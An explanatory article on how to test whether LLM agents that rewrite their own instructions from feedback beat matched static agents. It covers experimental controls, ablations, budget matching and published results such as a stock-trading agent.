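# Static versus self-revising LLM agents: how to test whether adapting from feedback helps

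## What are static and self-revising agents, and why compare them?

A self-revising agent is an AI system that rewrites its own instructions after receiving feedback on its performance. A static agent is the same kind of system with instructions that never change. Researchers compare the two to find out whether the rewriting helps.

### Agents and their rules

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent uses the same kind of model to carry out a task with several steps. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser, a database or a way to run code. The model writes an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses its next action based on that result. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent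 as a model combined with planning, tool use and memory.

The language model that drives an agent is called its base model. Training stores what the model learns in its weights, a very large set of numbers that normally stay fixed once the model is in use. All its other information comes from the prompt, the text it reads before it writes anything. A base model with fixed weights can therefore use information from an earlier task only if the current prompt includes a record of that task or a lesson from it.

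An agent's prompt describes the current task and can also hold its rules, which are standing guidance such as instructions, lessons and notes on what tends to go wrong. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) pastes the full list of lessons next to the description of each new task. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a larger store, searches it for the few notes most similar to the new task, and adds only those to the model's instructions. In both cases, changing the agent means editing text, which takes no training and works with commercial models whose weights the customer never sees.

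A static agent keeps its initial rules, R0, from the first task to the last. *Position* (2026), a preprint in favour of agents that improve after deployment, argues that a purely static model must get worse over long use because no finite training set covers every situation, changed interface and new constraint that an agent will meet. This is a reason to want some way of adapting, but it does not show whether an agent can adapt well by itself.

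### One revision cycle

A hypothetical agent files supplier invoices in a company's accounting system. It starts with two lines of rules: copy the supplier, date and amount into the form, then submit it. A cycle of revision might go as follows.

1. The agent files twenty invoices under R0.
2. The accounting system accepts nineteen and rejects one, with the message "purchase order number missing". This is the feedback.
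3. A reviser, often the same base model working under different instructions, reads the record of the failed attempt together with the message. It finds that the number was on the invoice's second page and that the agent had opened only the first.
4. The reviser adds a rule: read every page, and enter the purchase order number before submitting. The two old lines plus the new one make up R1.
5. Some designs now apply a validation gate. The agent files a separate set of invoices under R1, and R1 takes over only if it scores well enough there against R0.
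6. The agent files the next batch under whichever rules survived, and the cycle begins again.

The feedback here is unusually helpful because the error message identifies the fault. Many agents get only a pass or fail, a profit or loss, or another model's opinion of the work. With less information, the reviser has to guess more at step 3, and it can add a wrong guess to the rules as easily as a right one.

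The gate is meant to reject bad revisions. Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, ran a version of this cycle with three base models on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In each round, the agent worked through about 40 training tasks, the reviser proposed at most four edits, and the new rules replaced the old ones unless the validation score fell. The program also saved the best-scoring version and returned it at the end. Only 55 of the 388 proposed revisions set a new best score, so most brought no improvement even on the validation tasks that the gate uses.

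Passing a gate is also weak evidence that a revision helps if the gate's scores are noisy. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) examined seven revision methods on six models and found that the revisers produced helpful rewrites, but that selection by score was no better than chance at telling them from harmful ones.

### What changes when an agent "improves itself"

*Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) sorts self-improvement methods by what changes after feedback: an answer, stored experience, a program, or the model's parameters (weights).

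Changing an answer is the most limited of these. The invoice agent corrects the rejected invoice and resubmits it successfully. Because it keeps nothing from the correction, it approaches the next invoice exactly as it approached the last one. Retrying can still raise an agent's success rate a good deal.

A self-revising agent differs from a static one because it revises its rules and keeps the revisions, which change how it acts on later tasks. The definition in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) requires that an update come from the agent's own experience and have a persistent effect on how the agent acts. Liu and colleagues likewise distinguish extra computation spent on a single task from revised instructions that carry over to future tasks. Comparing self-revising and static agents is therefore a test of persistent rule revision.

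Changing an agent's weights is different from revising its rules, and the change can be temporary. In *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a model identified test questions where its predictions were uncertain. For each, it wrote a similar practice example, trained on it briefly, answered the question, and then went back to its original weights. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.48 percentage points across four benchmarks, although nothing carried over from one question to the next. A test of rules must keep the weights fixed, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the rules or the weights had changed the score.

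### Five designs, 2023 to 2025

In *Reflexion*, an early and influential design, an agent writes a short reflection after each failed attempt and reads it before trying the same task again (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). One task, in a text simulation of a household, was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent found a mug but looked for the lamp at the wrong desk and failed. It wrote in its reflection that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first, and its second attempt succeeded. The household agent kept its last three reflections.

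Reflexion's results on programming tasks show how much its success depends on accurate feedback. The agent judged its code by running tests it had written itself. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, only 1.4% of the programs that passed those tests were wrong, and Reflexion solved 91% of the problems, compared with 80% for the base model alone. On MBPP, a similar set, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, and Reflexion solved 77% of the problems, compared with 80% for the base model.

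Reflexion is closer to retrying than to lasting revision, because each reflection is used only in further attempts at the task that produced it. Zhao and colleagues built ExpeL partly to address this limitation. Their agent first practises on a set of training tasks, with Reflexion-style retries. A model then compares the failures with the successes and edits an initially empty list of general lessons. It can add a lesson, reword one, or vote one up or down. Each new lesson starts with a count of two and is removed if the count drops to zero. After training, the list no longer changes, so ExpeL is tested with what are called frozen rules. The agent gets a single attempt at each unseen task.

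In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), the model keeps a compact memory of strategies and pieces of code, which it continues to update at every question during the test. It never sees the correct answers, so it has to judge for itself whether a solution is worth keeping. This hurt weaker models, because they produced too few correct solutions to fill the memory with anything useful.

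An agent that repeatedly rewrites its whole memory risks losing useful detail. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening to a Dynamic Cheatsheet agent on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone and office apps. At step 60 the agent's notes had 18,282 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and its accuracy was 66.7%. At step 61 the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent with no notes. To avoid this, the paper's design stores rules as separate numbered items, each with counters for how often it helped or misled. One model role attempts the task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into small additions, which ordinary code merges into the list.

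Chen (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, found a slower version of the same decay. Models repeatedly rewrote expert-written instructions with no task, attempt or score to guide them. Every model tested did worse on every benchmark with the rewritten instructions, and after thirty rounds the average loss on one benchmark, SkillsBench, was 15 points. The rewrites first lost the content that the model would not have written unprompted, which was largely what had made the expert's version valuable.

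ReasoningBank, also from 2025, stores short strategy notes, each with a title, a one-line description and a lesson. After every task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, and the agent writes new notes from both successes and failures. It adds these to the store without changing the old notes, which avoids the collapse that Zhang and colleagues observed but also leaves in place any note based on a mistaken judgment.

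### Why a rising score is not enough

Suppose the accounting system accepts 80% of the invoice agent's filings in January and 90% in March, after the agent has revised its rules a dozen times. The new rules may have caused the increase, or the March invoices may have been easier, or the agent may have been lucky.

An agent's score can change by several points through luck alone. *Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same 40 coding tasks four times without changing their rules. In one series, an agent running on DeepSeek v4 Pro fell from 67.5% on the first pass to 60% on the last. In another, an agent running on GLM gained 7.5 points. The GLM agent also gained 7.5 points in the matching series where a revision method was used. Judging by the before-and-after scores alone, the method would seem to have added three solved tasks out of 40, but it produced no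 more improvement than the static agent showed without it.

To measure the effect of revising, experimenters need to know how the self-revising agent would have scored had it not revised. They can't observe this directly, so they use a control, which is an arm of the experiment (one of the conditions being compared) that differs from the arm of interest only in what is being tested. Here the control is the static agent, with the same base model, the same R0 and the same tasks. The estimated effect of revising is the self-revising agent's score minus the static agent's.

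The Dynamic Cheatsheet experiments used a control to separate the effect of memory from the effect of better instructions. On the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o solved 10% of cases with a plain prompt and 99% with the full system. The full system added a memory, but it also came with better instructions, including some on writing and running code. Suzgun and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-4o with those instructions and a permanently empty memory, and it solved 19%. So 9 of the 89 percentage points gained came from the instructions, and the other 80 appeared only once the model could store and reuse what it had found, in this case a short program that tries every combination.

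In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a finished system and run the rest again. Shinn and colleagues found that the full Reflexion agent solved 68% of 50 hard Rust programming problems, while the base model alone solved 60%. The agent's score fell to 60% without the written reflections and to 52% without the tests. The second result was below the base model's, apparently because the agent kept making harmful edits without tests to show when its program was already correct. A static agent is an ablation as well as a control, since it is the self-revising agent with the reviser removed.

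*MC-EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that play Minecraft, reports that "self-improvement cannot be claimed without controls". A static control is the minimum, and it shows only whether revising as a whole beat not revising. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) points out that final gains and ablations do not show whether any single edit addressed the failure that prompted it. Revising also tends to involve more than feedback, since a self-revising agent usually makes more model calls and reads a longer prompt than its static counterpart.

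## What must the two agents share, and what may differ?

Both agents should have the same base model, settings, initial rules, tools, prompt template, tasks, starting states and grader. The only difference should be that one agent is allowed to revise its rules. Other differences will emerge, such as in the agents' actions and token use, but they should all result from revising the rules.

### The protocol step by step

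For the invoice agent, the comparison could run as follows.

1. The experimenters fix the order in which the agents will file the invoices. They set other invoices aside as held-out tasks.
2. They write R0 and save a copy.
3. They record the exact version of the base model and fix its settings, such as the temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word). Both agents get the same tools, prompt template and step limit.
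4. Each agent gets its own copy of the accounting system, restored from the same backup.
5. Both agents file the first batch under R0, and the same grader scores both.
6. The reviser reads the self-revising agent's attempts and feedback and writes R1. The static agent keeps R0.
7. Both agents file the next batch, and the cycle repeats until the sequence ends.
8. At fixed points, the experimenters copy the current rules and test the copy on the held-out invoices with revision switched off.
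9. They subtract the static agent's score from the self-revising agent's score on each task and average the differences.

The test has to score each answer before the agent revises itself, or the answer could benefit from its own feedback. *GenMem* (2026) describes an agent that edits its memory while answering a stream of queries. Its evolving and frozen agents start with the same memory and see the same queries, and the program scores each answer before the memory can change.

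The static agent should also keep the machinery around the rules, such as tools and prompt sections. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (Hu, Liang and Zhu, 2026) studies an agent that operates desktop programs and builds a library of written procedures. The static version has the same lookup tool and the same place in its prompt for a list of procedures, but the list stays empty. Without these, the two agents would have had different tools and prompts before either had learned anything. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) measures the effect of such machinery by comparing a plain agent, the same agent with a memory system in its neutral starting state, and the agent with an evolved memory. Adding the neutral memory system made no detectable difference on four models, so any gain over it comes from the evolution.

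A reviser that runs on a stronger model than the agent is harder to control for. In Hu and colleagues' system, one model operated the desktop and another, Kimi K2.5, wrote the procedures. In *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the prompts of several other models. One of them, Qwen3 32B, rose from 15.00% to 91.40% on a set of school mathematics problems. Claude might have written part of the improved prompt without seeing any errors. Comparison with a static agent can't measure how large that part is, which is one reason for the additional arms described below.

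Two arms with the same settings can still start with different scores. Hu and colleagues ran each arm once per application, and both agents were equivalent for the first five passes through the tasks because their procedure libraries were empty. Yet in those passes the self-revising agent scored 6.7 points lower than the other in the Thunderbird mail program and 9.1 points higher in LibreOffice Writer. Once it had procedures to use, its lead in Writer was 11.8 points, only 2.7 more than before. The experimenters could have removed the early gap by running the first five passes once and giving both arms the result, although chance could still have separated the arms afterwards.

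Li and colleagues check for such gaps in Trace Evolution Bench by comparing the arms' scores before the first revision. They treat a pair as matched only if the scores are less than 10 points apart. One excluded pair scored 5% and 72.5% on the same 40 tasks, which looks more like a fault in the run than chance.

Models and software can also change during a study. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write control programs for robots. The provider retired one of the models partway through, so that model's runs with a library covered only 58 of the 105 tasks in the hardest set. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the game Slay the Spire 2, which changed versions between two batches of runs. If all the static runs came before such a change and all the revising runs after it, any effect of the change would look like an effect of revising. Running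 the static and revising agents side by side avoids this.

### What the comparison estimates

Let R(t) be the rules after t revisions, so that R(0) is R0. The revising procedure, U, produces the next rules from the current rules, the latest attempts and the feedback on them:

R(t+1) = U(R(t), attempts, feedback)

The static agent still has R0, so the effect of revising at step t is a difference between two expected scores on the same task:

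effect(t) = expected score under R(t) − expected score under R0

The expected score is the average over many repeats, which evens out random variation. At step 0 the two agents have identical rules, so the effect is zero and any measured gap between their scores comes from random variation or a mistake.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect in nearly the same way for agents on simulated trading tasks. The paper tests each agent before any learning and after each of five opportunities to revise. Every comparison pairs the two agents at the same checkpoint, on the same test episode and in the same repeat. Its U cannot access future tasks or held-out test results.

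Their U also includes chance, since a reviser can write different rules from the same evidence. One complete run therefore estimates the effect of only one set of rules. Testing whether a revising procedure usually helps requires several complete runs, each with its own revisions.

A result obtained with one U may not hold for another. *SHARP* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stock-trading agent whose rules have the form "if this condition holds, make this adjustment". In one arm, a reviser changed a few individual rules per round. In another, it could rewrite the whole prompt freely, with the same initial rules, model, diagnosis of losses, number of rounds and validation gate. On technology stocks, with GPT-4o-mini as the base model, the static agent returned 7.3%, the agent with rule-by-rule edits returned 33.2%, and the agent with free rewriting lost 12.1%. An experimenter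 who had tested only free rewriting might have concluded that revising from profit and loss does harm.

The effect also depends on the task. The rule "Read every page" helps the invoice agent with a two-page invoice but only adds a little time on a one-page invoice. If the self-revising agent received more two-page invoices than the static agent, the difference between their average scores would not measure the rule's effect.

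The average effect over the whole sequence matters to a company that uses the agent while it learns, because the early revisions, including the bad ones, affect its work. A company that plans to copy the finished rules to other offices cares more about the effect at the end.

Some experimenters compare improvements rather than scores. Li and colleagues subtract the static agent's gain since its first test from the self-revising agent's gain over the same period. In one series, the self-revising agent gained 7.5 points while the static agent lost 7.5, a difference of 15. If the two agents truly start equal, this method estimates the same effect as comparing final scores, but it adds the random error in both starting scores. In another series, the self-revising agent started at 27.5% and the static agent at 37.5%. The difference in gains was 45 points, 10 of which reflected the self-revising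 agent's lower start. Li and colleagues excluded that pair too.

### What "the same inputs" means

The static and self-revising agents can receive identical data if their actions don't alter what they see next. SHARP nearly meets this condition. On each simulated trading day, both agents read the same dated news, past prices and market indicators, regardless of what they bought the day before. Their holdings and profits differ, so their feedback does too.

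This works because the simulation ignores how the agent's own trades affect prices. Chen and colleagues consider that effect negligible for large technology stocks but material in less heavily traded sectors such as biotechnology. If the trades were large enough, a real self-revising trader would face slightly different prices from a static one. Lin and colleagues' benchmark includes both situations. In half of the task sequences, the agent can't influence prices. In the other half, it trades against five fixed opponents, and an imbalance of orders moves later prices.

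In most agent tasks, one action changes the options for the next. If one invoice agent opens the second page and the other doesn't, only the first sees the purchase order number there. The two then have different information. Forcing them back onto the same path would remove the effect under study, so experimenters can match only the task and its starting state.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example of this, although its agents do not revise rules between tasks. An agent has to find out why a simulated greenhouse or data centre is underperforming, and it may run up to 15 experiments that it chooses itself. Two agents that choose different experiments collect different evidence, but the hidden causes and the available controls are the same for both. When the researchers change the agent's memory or budget, they are therefore comparing results on the same simulated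 system.

A simulated robot's starting state includes details that have little to do with language. The paired runs in *ETA* (2026) use the same tools, basic instructions, grasping method, calibration, budget and task random seed. They differ only in whether the agent can use the experience under test.

Both agents must also start each later task from the same state. Otherwise, an agent that gathered wood in one Minecraft task could begin the next with a better tool and score higher even if its rules were no better. *MC-EvoBench* therefore resets the world and empties the inventory before each target task, so that only a declared record of experience, such as a memory file, carries over. Similarly, if one of the invoice agents created a duplicate supplier in January, the experimenters should restore the database before the February test.

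In real use, an agent with better rules also leaves a tidier database, which makes its later work easier. Resetting the database excludes this benefit. An experiment without resets would include it, but could no longer separate the effect of the agent's rules from the effect of the state of its records. It would also need many independent runs of the whole task sequence, because one early accident could affect every later score.

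A physical robot's surroundings can't be restored from a backup. Wang and colleagues had their agents learn to undo each task, for instance by taking a banana back out of a bowl, and an operator arranged the scenes by hand for the final test. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) recommends counting human resets as part of the budget, since a self-revising robot could otherwise receive more human help than the static one.

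### Four arms instead of two

Comparing only a static agent with a self-revising one can't isolate the value of feedback, because revising also brings extra attempts and a longer prompt. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes two systems that both fail at first, then give the same correct answer and so get the same final score. One used information about why its first proposal was wrong, while the other kept generating proposals until one succeeded.

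Two additional arms help to tell these cases apart. A static agent with extra budget may spend as much as the self-revising agent, for example on fresh attempts from which it keeps the best. A further agent revises its rules as often as the real one, but from feedback that carries no information about its performance. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

| Arm | Score | Gain over the row above | What the gain represents |
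|---|---:|---:|---|
| Static | 50 | | |
| Static with extra budget | 56 | 6 | More attempts or computation |
| Revising from uninformative feedback | 57 | 1 | Rewriting the rules, whatever the feedback |
| Revising from real feedback | 62 | 5 | Information in the feedback |

The total gain is the sum of the three steps:

62 − 50 = (56 − 50) + (57 − 56) + (62 − 57) = 6 + 1 + 5 = 12

Feedback accounts for 5 of the 12 points here. A two-arm experiment would have shown only the 12-point difference, and a hasty reader would have credited all of it to feedback.

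The step from 56 to 57 includes every effect that rewriting has without useful evidence. A stronger reviser might add general knowledge, or a longer prompt might make the agent more careful. This step can also be negative, because needless rewriting can damage good rules.

Wang and colleagues use a shorter ladder of three conditions: the best of three short sessions, one long session with an empty library, and one long session with a library of code and notes from earlier tasks. The total difference is the effect of the longer session plus the effect of the library. On RoboLab, their hardest set of simulated tasks, GPT-5.6-sol scored 46.9% with an empty library and 42.4% with its own library, a loss of 4.5 points. If the researchers had compared only the first and last conditions, a large gain from longer sessions could have hidden that loss.

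The last two arms of the four-arm ladder, uninformative feedback and real feedback, should differ only in the feedback, because that makes its effect easiest to interpret. Liu and colleagues used this kind of control in their study of agent skills. They compared revisers that saw only failed attempts, only successful ones, or both, and kept the starting instructions, models, revision procedure, validation rule and number of rounds the same in every arm.

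If the reviser receives meaningless feedback but a validation gate uses real scores to decide which revisions survive, real information about performance still enters the uninformative arm. The last step then measures only what the reviser gains from reading feedback. This can be a reasonable design, but the experimenters should report it. The static agent with extra budget raises a similar problem, since it too needs some signal to pick its best attempt.

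Experimenters also disagree about what the budget includes. Lin and colleagues counted the tokens for attempts, validation and revision. The static agent used 33.9 million tokens, and an agent using the revision method SkillBoost used 120.7 million. Writing and revising the rules took 22.0 million, about a quarter of the additional 86.8 million. Most of the extra tokens therefore went to running and checking the agent, and a control that matched only the tokens used for writing and revising rules would have had far too small a budget.

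Li and colleagues' limit of 500,000 tokens per round covers practice attempts but excludes validation and the reviser's calls. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) counts tokens from both evolution and task evaluation when it compares methods at equal token use. Wang and colleagues match development time and also record tokens, simulator steps and graphics-processor time. None of these measures is right for every purpose, and two arms can be equal on one but far apart on another. Total tokens are a sensible default for agents that only read and write text.

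### Why the split is not unique

The sum above always works because the intermediate scores cancel. Extra budget may not be worth 6 points to every agent, though, because its value can depend on what else the agent has.

Suppose the experimenters also test a self-revising agent without extra budget, and it scores 52. Starting from the static agent's 50, they can add the two ingredients in either order:

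| Order | First gain | Second gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Budget, then revising | Budget: 56 − 50 = 6 | Revising: 62 − 56 = 6 | 12 |
| Revising, then budget | Revising: 52 − 50 = 2 | Budget: 62 − 52 = 10 | 12 |

Revising adds 2 points if it is introduced before the extra attempts and 6 if it is introduced after them. The order matters only because the two interact. Extra attempts give the reviser more evidence, and better rules make further attempts more productive, so using both gains 4 points more than the sum of what each gains alone. Averaging over the two orders credits the extra attempts with 8 points and revising with 4, but this is a convention for dividing the joint gain, and no experiment can show that it is the correct one.

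The ESPO experiments found this kind of interaction in a real system. Liu and colleagues generated new prompts with four strategies instead of one and chose among the prompts by repeatedly resampling the validation examples. The additional strategies improved accuracy by 2.6% in one comparison. Without resampling, they lowered it by 1.20%, because a larger pool gives a poor selection method more chances to pick a prompt that scored well by luck.

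A ladder of agent versions can also omit the combination needed to isolate one component's effect. Cheng and colleagues tested five versions of their game-playing agent over ten games each. The version with no added support won three games, and the version with a fuller prompt won four. Adding written strategy guides raised this to six, and adding summaries of past games as well left it at six. No version had the summaries without the guides, so the summaries might still help an agent that lacks the guides. Cheng and colleagues also warn that their first two versions differ in several prompt features, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to any one feature.

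Experimenters can test every combination when only a few ingredients matter, but some combinations in the four-arm ladder do not exist because informative feedback can't be added to an agent that never revises. The arms are ordered so that each one addresses a natural objection to the one before. Experimenters should report the gain from each arm to the next. The last gain measures the value of real feedback to an agent that already has the budget and already revises.

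### Weak or carefully tuned initial rules

The choice of initial rules, R0, can change the result more than any other choice in the protocol. A bad R0 may look fair because both agents receive it, but only the self-revising agent can replace it.

Liu and colleagues started ESPO from deliberately bad prompts, such as "Refuse to answer" and an instruction to lean towards "negative" when judging the sentiment of tweets. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 31.12% to 74.67%. They explained that carefully tuned prompts leave little room for improvement, so competing methods end up within one or two points of each other. Weak prompts are suitable for testing which of several revising methods recovers best, but they greatly exaggerate the benefit of revision over a static agent, because nobody would deploy an agent instructed to refuse.

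The same problem can arise less obviously when the initial rules are sensible. SHARP started with generic financial heuristics. Under one of them, the agent cut a signal's strength by 70% if the stock had already moved more than 3% in the direction of the news. During the 2025 rally in AI stocks, the reviser turned this into a trend-following rule, while the static agent had to keep the original. Some of the apparent gain from revising may therefore reflect how poorly the original rule suited those months, and a static agent without it would have been harder to beat.

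Carefully tuned initial rules may already contain what the reviser would have learned, in which case the effect can be close to zero even if the revising works well. No level of detail is neutral either, because optimisers respond to it differently. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) compares optimisers from three starting instructions. COPRO improved as the starting instruction became more detailed, while SIMBA did best from a concise one and could get worse with more detail, possibly because it adds rules to the existing text and a detailed start leaves it less freedom.

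The best solution is to run the comparison from two starting points. One R0 should be a short, competent instruction like one a user would write in a few minutes. The other should be the best rules a person can write in a stated amount of time with the same practice tasks. Improving on the short instruction shows that revising can replace some human work, but a gain over the person's best rules is stronger evidence because it shows that revising adds something the person missed.

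### One batch revision, and frozen final rules

Some of the benefit of feedback may come simply from having the data, without repeated revisions. To test this, experimenters can let an agent complete all its practice tasks under R0, give the reviser the full record once, and then freeze the revised rules. This agent isn't strictly static, since its rules change once, so it belongs in an additional arm alongside the unchanged agent.

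A clear advantage of a batch is that a reviser that sees fifty errors together may notice a common cause, whereas one that sees three at a time may write three narrow rules. Liu and colleagues designed ESPO around this idea, and it diagnoses all the practice errors together. ESPO averaged 74.67%, against 70.91% for GEPA, which reflects on a few errors per round. ESPO's prompts were also 47% shorter. The two methods also differ in how they generate and select prompts, so only part of the difference can be attributed to batch diagnosis.

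The series also has an advantage. After its first revision, the invoice agent may get past the missing purchase order number and run into a tax problem that it never reached under R0. Its later records then contain errors that the batch reviser never sees. The two arms can have the same practice tasks or the same records, but usually not both. Matching the tasks is better for deciding which procedure to use.

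An even simpler arm puts the raw practice history into the prompt, with no reviser. *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used one in a test where agents had to infer hidden categories, such as the founding members of an airline alliance, from a few corrected examples. With the weaker of two base models, GPT-6-Luna, the best revising methods correctly excluded 6–12% of the category members they had never seen in practice, while the agent given the raw history excluded 20%. With the stronger GPT-6-Sol, two of the revising methods did better than the raw history. For the weaker model, comparing the revising methods only with an unchanged agent would have shown a small gain from revising, but not that the revisers had discarded useful evidence.

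Experimenters can also freeze the final rules and give them to a new agent from the start. This tests whether the finished rules work well on their own or whether the agent has to keep revising them to do well. If the frozen agent matches the self-revising one on later tasks, the continued revisions added nothing on those tasks. If it does worse, conditions may have changed since the last revision.

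The new run should not count as a fair test on the original sequence, because the final rules contain lessons from those tasks. The agent would start the first task with advice drawn from that task's answer. The frozen rules should be tested on held-out tasks or, for trading, on a later period. SHARP follows this design. Its agent revises the rules over four months, a fifth month is used for validation, and the best rules stay fixed for a two-month test.

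### What to match and what to log

The program that runs the experiment can also create differences between the two agents. In *GDPevo* (2026), a separate AI agent prepares the files, starts the runs and collects the scores. Such an agent could mistakenly give a set of rules to the wrong test attempt, so its model, prompt, permissions and retry policy have to stay fixed too. *GDPevo* also gives each run its own identifier, workspace and complete trace.

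Experimenters should decide in advance how to handle crashes. When Cheng and colleagues ran other developers' agents for comparison, they repeated games that failed for technical reasons instead of counting them as losses. For their main comparison, they used the first ten completed games of each version, which kept them from choosing the most favourable ten. They also published the prompts and a fingerprint of the frozen memory files, so others can check which rules an agent had when it played.

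| Part of the experiment | Match across the arms | Log for each run |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Exact version, temperature, reasoning setting, output limit | Version returned by the provider, date and time |
| Rules | R0 and the place for rules in the prompt | Every version, including rejected proposals |
| Reviser | Model, instructions and schedule in all revising arms | Its full input and output |
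| Tools and software | Tools, permissions, step limit, software version | Updates, errors and tool calls |
| Tasks | Practice tasks, their order, held-out tasks | Task identifiers and the order used |
| Starting state | Backup, random seed or physical scene | Every reset, including human help |
| Grader | Version, criteria and time of scoring | Score and reason for each attempt |
| Budget | Total allowance, except in the plain static arm | Tokens for attempts, validation and revision; time |
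| Failed runs | Rule for retries and exclusions | Every crash, retry and excluded run |

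## What have comparisons with a matched static agent found?

Self-revising agents often outperform matched static agents, but the margin varies widely, and in some settings revising lowers the score. Few studies include the extra experimental arms needed to determine whether feedback produced the gain.

### An agent that edits its trading rules

SHARP, the stock-trading agent built by Chen and colleagues, allows an unusually clean comparison because its static and self-revising versions start with the same written rules. Each rule has an identifier, a category, a condition and an action. One initial rule reduces every forecast of a rising price by 30% when the VIX, an index of expected swings in the US stock market, is above 25. Another caps the agent's confidence at 0.4 when it has fewer than three news articles about a company. All sectors share six rules, and each adds one to four of its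 own.

For each stock, the base model takes the rules, the news and recent prices as input and outputs a return forecast, a confidence level and a list of the rules it applied. Ordinary code ranks the 16 stocks in a sector by forecast times confidence, buys the top five and bets against the bottom five. The two sides are equal in value, so a general rise or fall in the market has little effect on the result.

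The self-revising agent goes through five rounds of revision:

1. The agent trades through four months of past data under its current rules.
2. A separate model call diagnoses the 20 worst days. It reads the news, forecasts, applied rules and actual returns, and looks for errors that recur on at least three days.
3. Another call proposes up to three edits, each of which adds, changes or removes one rule.
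4. The agent trades through a fifth month under the edited rules. The program accepts them if they earn no more than half a percentage point less than the best version so far.

The program then freezes the version with the best result in the fifth month, and the agent trades with it for two more months. Chen and colleagues ran this procedure for three periods, starting from the initial rules each time. The three tests cover about 122 trading days in total, from September 2025 to March 2026. The training data of both main models end before the trading period begins, so neither could have memorised the prices.

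| Base model | Stocks | Static return (%) | Self-revising return (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | AI and technology | 7.3 | 33.2 | 25.9 |
| | Biotech | −8.7 | 12.7 | 21.4 |
| | Consumer | 3.1 | 16.8 | 13.7 |
| | Average | 0.6 | 20.9 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | AI and technology | −6.4 | 22.9 | 29.3 |
| | Biotech | 6.2 | 17.8 | 11.6 |
| | Consumer | −12.9 | −0.5 | 12.4 |
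| | Average | −4.4 | 13.4 | 17.8 |

Revising raised the return in all six pairs. It also raised the three-sector average by 9.8 points with Qwen2.5-72B and by 12.9 points with Llama-3.3-70B, two models with downloadable weights. Random stock picks lost an average of 8.0% because of trading costs, so even the static agents beat chance on average.

The self-revising agent's six wins out of six are weaker evidence than they seem, because all six pairs cover the same 122 days and two companies, Amazon and Tesla, are in both the technology and the consumer group. Higher returns could also come with more risk. With GPT-4.1-mini, the self-revising agent's technology portfolio fell as much as 27.3% from its peak, compared with 19.2% for the static agent's.

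The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much luck could matter. If daily returns are roughly independent, then

total return ÷ its standard error ≈ Sharpe ratio × √(number of days ÷ 252)

Here the Sharpe ratio is the average daily return divided by its day-to-day variation, scaled up to a year of 252 trading days. The static GPT-4o-mini agent had a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 on technology stocks, which makes the right-hand side about 0.52. Its 7.3% return therefore has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and the self-revising agent's 33.2% return has a standard error of about 19 points. Both agents choose from the same stocks, so some of this luck affects them equally and cancels out in the difference. Working out how much would require their paired daily returns. Chen and colleagues describe the three periods as "directional out-of-sample evidence" and don't claim statistical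 significance.

### Does diagnosing errors explain the gain?

Besides the free-rewriting arm described earlier, Chen and colleagues tested an agent that revises its rules without first diagnosing its errors. With GPT-4o-mini and technology stocks, the results were:

| Arm | Return (%) | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---:|---:|
| Static | 7.3 | 0.75 |
| Revising without diagnosing the worst days | 7.1 | 0.73 |
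| Revising with diagnosis, rule by rule | 33.2 | 2.45 |
| Revising with diagnosis, by free rewriting | −12.1 | −0.84 |

The agent that revised without diagnosis and the static agent had returns only 0.2 points apart. This suggests that diagnosis accounts for the whole gain, but it is weak evidence that edits are useless unless the reviser knows what went wrong. Each return has a standard error of around 14 points, so the small gap could easily be a coincidence, and undiagnosed revision might help or harm somewhat.

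The 26.1-point gap between revising with and without diagnosis is better evidence. The agent without diagnosis is similar to the uninformative-feedback control on the four-arm ladder. It also had the same number of rounds and the same validation gate as the agent with diagnosis, and this partly addresses the objection about budget. But the gate uses real returns, so the gap estimates only what diagnosis adds to an agent that already selects its edits by profit.

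The diagnosis adds a model call that reads a lot of market news. A stricter control would keep this call but give it randomly chosen days, or the worst days of another sector. If the return stayed near 33%, the extra reading would explain it better than identifying errors would.

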